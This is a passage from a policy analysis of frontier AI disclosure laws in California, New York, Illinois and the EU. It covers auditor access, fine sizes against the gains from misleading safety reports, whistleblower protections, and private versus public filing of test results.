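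The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material it reasonably needs. To protect secrets, the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary. State officials can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

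An auditor with access to test logs could catch a false score that no outsider would notice. But the auditor's job is to check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. If that framework promises "appropriate measures" at a "significant" level of risk, the auditor may have to approve almost anything the developer does. Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make the summaries easier to compare but won't supply scores that developers leave out.

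| Law | Status in December 2026 | Test details required | Who receives them | Would a vague report comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The public, but the state alone for internal use | Probably, unless it is misleading |
| EU code of practice | In force for signatories | Methods, elicitation, comparisons, samples and reasons for accepting the risk | The AI Office, with some public summaries | Probably not |
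| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Similar to California | The public and state officials | Probably, unless new rules demand more |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California, but machine-readable | The public, with fuller access for the auditor | Probably, unless it is misleading |

New York and Illinois can't have fined anyone under these laws yet, because neither law has taken effect.

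### Whether the fines are large enough

A developer thinking of misleading the public can compare the expected fine with the gain. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. The gain might be the revenue from releasing a model a week earlier.

The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer in California has revenue of just over $500 million a year. If it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000, which is less than two hours of revenue.

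| Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it | Chance of detection needed to outweigh a week's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 18 hours | Even 100% is too low |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation, $3 million | 2.2 days | Even 100% is too low |
| Earlier version of SB 53, $10 million | 7.3 days | 96% |
| EU, 3% of annual turnover | 11 days | 64% |

The $10 million maximum comes from an earlier version of the bill. Lawmakers reduced it to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

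These figures overstate the temptation in one respect, because the company's existing products keep earning money while a new model waits. If an early release added only a tenth of a week's revenue, California's fine would offset the gain at a 96 percent chance of detection, and the EU's at about 6 percent. But a company with ten times the revenue would take in enough to cover California's maximum fine in less than two hours, while the EU's limit would rise with its revenue.

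A misleading system card could also contain several violations, and a company caught publishing one may lose customers and investors. For a developer preparing to sell shares, that loss could be worse than any of these fines.

Detecting a false statement may depend on the developer's own staff. Under SB 53, developers may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if those employees report a suspected violation to the attorney general. This protection is much more useful when developers have to publish specific claims, because employees can then support a report with evidence. If the published score is 71 percent and an employee knows the model scored 85, the employee can produce the test log, whereas an employee who thinks "moderate ability" is too mild has only an opinion to report.

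A state could also stop a company from releasing a model until its report is complete. A company loses about as much from a week's delay as it would gain from releasing a week early, so the penalty automatically adjusts to that gain. The Illinois General Assembly has already used a similar sanction for a different document. From January 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement identifying the company, its offices and its main owners. The state's emergency management agency can require other information in the statement, but it is unclear whether that could include test results.

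### Private filing or publication

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

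Private filing lets a regulator see dangerous details and trade secrets that a developer has good reason not to publish. But the regulator is the reader most able to restrict the developer, so the conflict of interest remains. Few people see a private filing, so few can complain if it is vague. Reed and colleagues found the gaps in the 2025 biology reports because those reports were public, and a small state office might not have noticed them. Customers, investors and researchers learn nothing from a private filing unless the regulator acts on it. Private filing also removes the discipline that can come from having to tell investors and regulators the same thing.

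Private and public disclosures can support each other. If a developer privately files a virology score of 71 percent, compared with 54 percent for experts, but publicly describes the model's ability as "limited", the regulator has written evidence that the developer knew its model outscored experts. That would make "limited" much easier to challenge as misleading. Comparing a private filing with the public statement would also have revealed the doubt that Anthropic left out of its August 2026 public estimate of its research speedup.

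A regulator could routinely compare each developer's public summary with its private filing and publish a short statement on whether the summary fairly reflects the filing. California doesn't require this. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with combined, anonymised information on serious safety incidents, but it doesn't have to cover the confidential risk assessments.

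The developer could still publish its verdict, threshold, score and margin of error, since these would rarely help an attacker. It could give the test questions, attack methods and unfixed weaknesses only to the regulator.
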